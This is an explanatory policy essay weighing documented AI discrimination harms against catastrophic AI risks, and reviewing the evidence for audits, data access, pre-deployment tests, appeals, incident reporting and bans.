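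The survey's design probably lowered the ranking of bias. It divided bias into two risks, discrimination and unequal performance between groups, which could split the votes of people worried about both. The severity scale also made high ratings hard to reach. For unequal treatment, "clear to systemic discrimination" counted as minor, the second of five levels, and the fourth level required something like apartheid.

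The Dutch benefits scandal is hard to rate on this scale. Judged as unequal treatment, it would probably rank as minor or substantial, the second or third level. Judged as a financial loss, it would rank as severe, the fourth level, because the roughly €1.8 billion in compensation falls between $100 million and $10 billion, although software caused only part of that loss. The experts did not all use the scale the same way, and some focused on money or deaths.

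One expert estimated that discrimination by AI systems had a 70% chance of causing substantial harm and a 30% chance of causing severe harm, and that sensible precautions would lower these chances only to 60% and 20%. Another, discussing the kidney test that overestimated Black patients' kidney function, asked whether its harm should be compared with perfect care or with whatever test those patients would otherwise have received. The choice of comparison can change whether a system counts as harmful at all, and it can't be made by ranking risks.

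There is also reason to be cautious about the estimates for catastrophe. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with sensible precautions. For discrimination, a catastrophe would mean something like systemic oppression across the world or losses above $100 billion. Giving every risk on such a varied list at least a 5% chance suggests that the experts may have overestimated small probabilities. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

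Bias ranks higher in counts of past cases. The AI Incident Database classifies 115 incidents as unfair discrimination or misrepresentation, compared with 105 for false information and 84 for disinformation and surveillance. But a single offensive answer can count the same as a case involving thousands of families, and the database contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

The major scientific reviews now cover bias less than they used to. The International AI Safety Report dropped the topic in 2026 as a decision about scope, not because of a finding that bias had become less serious. The United Nations panel's preliminary report of July 2026 added little on the subject. Policymakers who rely on these reviews could easily mistake the reduced coverage for a judgment that bias matters less than other risks.

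### Present harms or catastrophes first?

People who would put present harms first can point to identifiable victims and remedies that work. Dutch authorities have already ruined families, and American police have jailed people after false matches. Changing one label cut the hospital software's measured bias by 84%, without any new technology. Acting on such cases would also give agencies practice at inspecting AI before the stakes rise. On this view, governments should not take money from problems they can already measure and fix to address uncertain future harms.

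The argument for putting catastrophic risks first rests on scale and irreversibility. For example, a policy that reduced the chance of an event that kills a million people by only 0.1 percentage points would save 1,000 lives on average. Societies can also compensate victims of a biased system and learn from the mistake, as the Dutch are slowly doing, but they might not recover from a pandemic caused by an engineered virus. Laws, courts and agencies already deal with discrimination, while the institutions for preventing AI catastrophes are new. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Delphi team, argues that most risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

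The arithmetic holds only if the policy reduces the risk, which is hard to check for an event that has never happened. Equally, a harm is not large just because it is easy to measure. Neither argument justifies ignoring the other kind of risk, and a government can compare what another million dollars would achieve on each without deciding which matters more overall.

Concern about catastrophic AI risks may compete less with concern about bias than the debate suggests. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, which remained their greater concern. The experiments did not test how legislators divide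 their time or how funders divide their budgets, where the competition is more direct.

Some measures address both discrimination and catastrophic risk. Inspectors with access to a company's models and records can look for racial bias as well as dangerous capabilities. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, developers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of fundamental rights as well as deaths. But testing whether a chatbot can help build a weapon does not measure how it ranks CVs. A law that covers only the most powerful models would also exclude most of the hiring, welfare and court software in the documented cases, which was far too simple to pose a catastrophic risk.

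### Which measures have evidence behind them?

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making Charts* (2025) lists many possible safeguards, including bias audits, regular reviews of high-risk systems and disclosure when a system turns out to have a disparate impact. The documented cases support some of these measures much better than others.

Among the policy priorities, giving researchers access to data has the best record. ProPublica needed Florida's open-records law to study COMPAS, and the hospital study required the software's scores alongside medical records. Bommasani and colleagues explain why other methods could not have replaced the data from pymetrics. A study of one employer doesn't show what happens when people apply elsewhere, an experiment with invented applicants doesn't reveal how an algorithm reached its decision, and an audit of a model before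 use doesn't show what happens to real applicants. So far, access has depended mostly on open-records laws or a company's goodwill. A legal right to access would have to protect applicants' privacy and trade secrets, for example by letting approved researchers analyse the data on a secure computer without taking copies.

Strong evidence also supports auditing each position separately, because pooling the pymetrics data hid the adverse impact on Black applicants. Small employers may have too few applicants for a useful test of any one job. They could combine similar jobs, or the vendor could test the model both across clients and for each client. The New York law shows that an audit requirement has little effect if nobody checks who it covers.

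Tests before use can find large problems cheaply, as the laboratory test of the British police software did, although police had already used the software for years. They are less reliable at predicting how a system will behave in use. In Amsterdam's pilot, a model that had passed its tests on old welfare applications became biased in the opposite direction on new ones. A test before use therefore needs a follow-up on real cases. The organisation also needs to decide in advance what result would stop the launch, because once it has paid for a system, it will find reasons to accept a bad result.

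Rights of appeal work best when a person can prove the system wrong. Alain Vizcay Osorio could show that he had not been at the bank in Kentucky, and a courier can show his face. A rejected job applicant usually has no such proof and may not even suspect a problem. The Future of Privacy Forum also lists alternative procedures for people with a legal right to accommodations, such as a disabled applicant who cannot play a timed game. These protect applicants better than an appeal because they apply before the rejection. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that developers and governments should bear most of the responsibility for controlling AI, and the people affected by it little.

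Incident reports are useful for failures such as wrongful arrests, which involve a named victim and a clear mistake. They are much less useful for a 10-point gap in selection rates, because no single rejection looks like an incident. Reports of wrongful arrests also cannot be used to calculate an error rate unless police publish the number of searches.

The evidence on bans is the most mixed. A ban makes sense when a use would be unacceptable even with accurate software, or when nobody has found a safe way to do it. Banning arrests based only on a face match is easy to defend, because it removes a known cause of harm while still letting police use matches as leads. Banning face recognition altogether gives up its benefits and can be hard to enforce. After San Francisco and Austin restricted face recognition, police in both cities asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them, the Washington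 Post reported in 2024.

A ban may also restore an older process that was no fairer. Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing in 2020, but police there still have to decide where to patrol, and conventional crime maps produced feedback loops in the Baltimore simulation too. The EU has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality. That ban generally does not cover systems that forecast where crime will happen, though researchers have studied feedback loops most closely in those systems.
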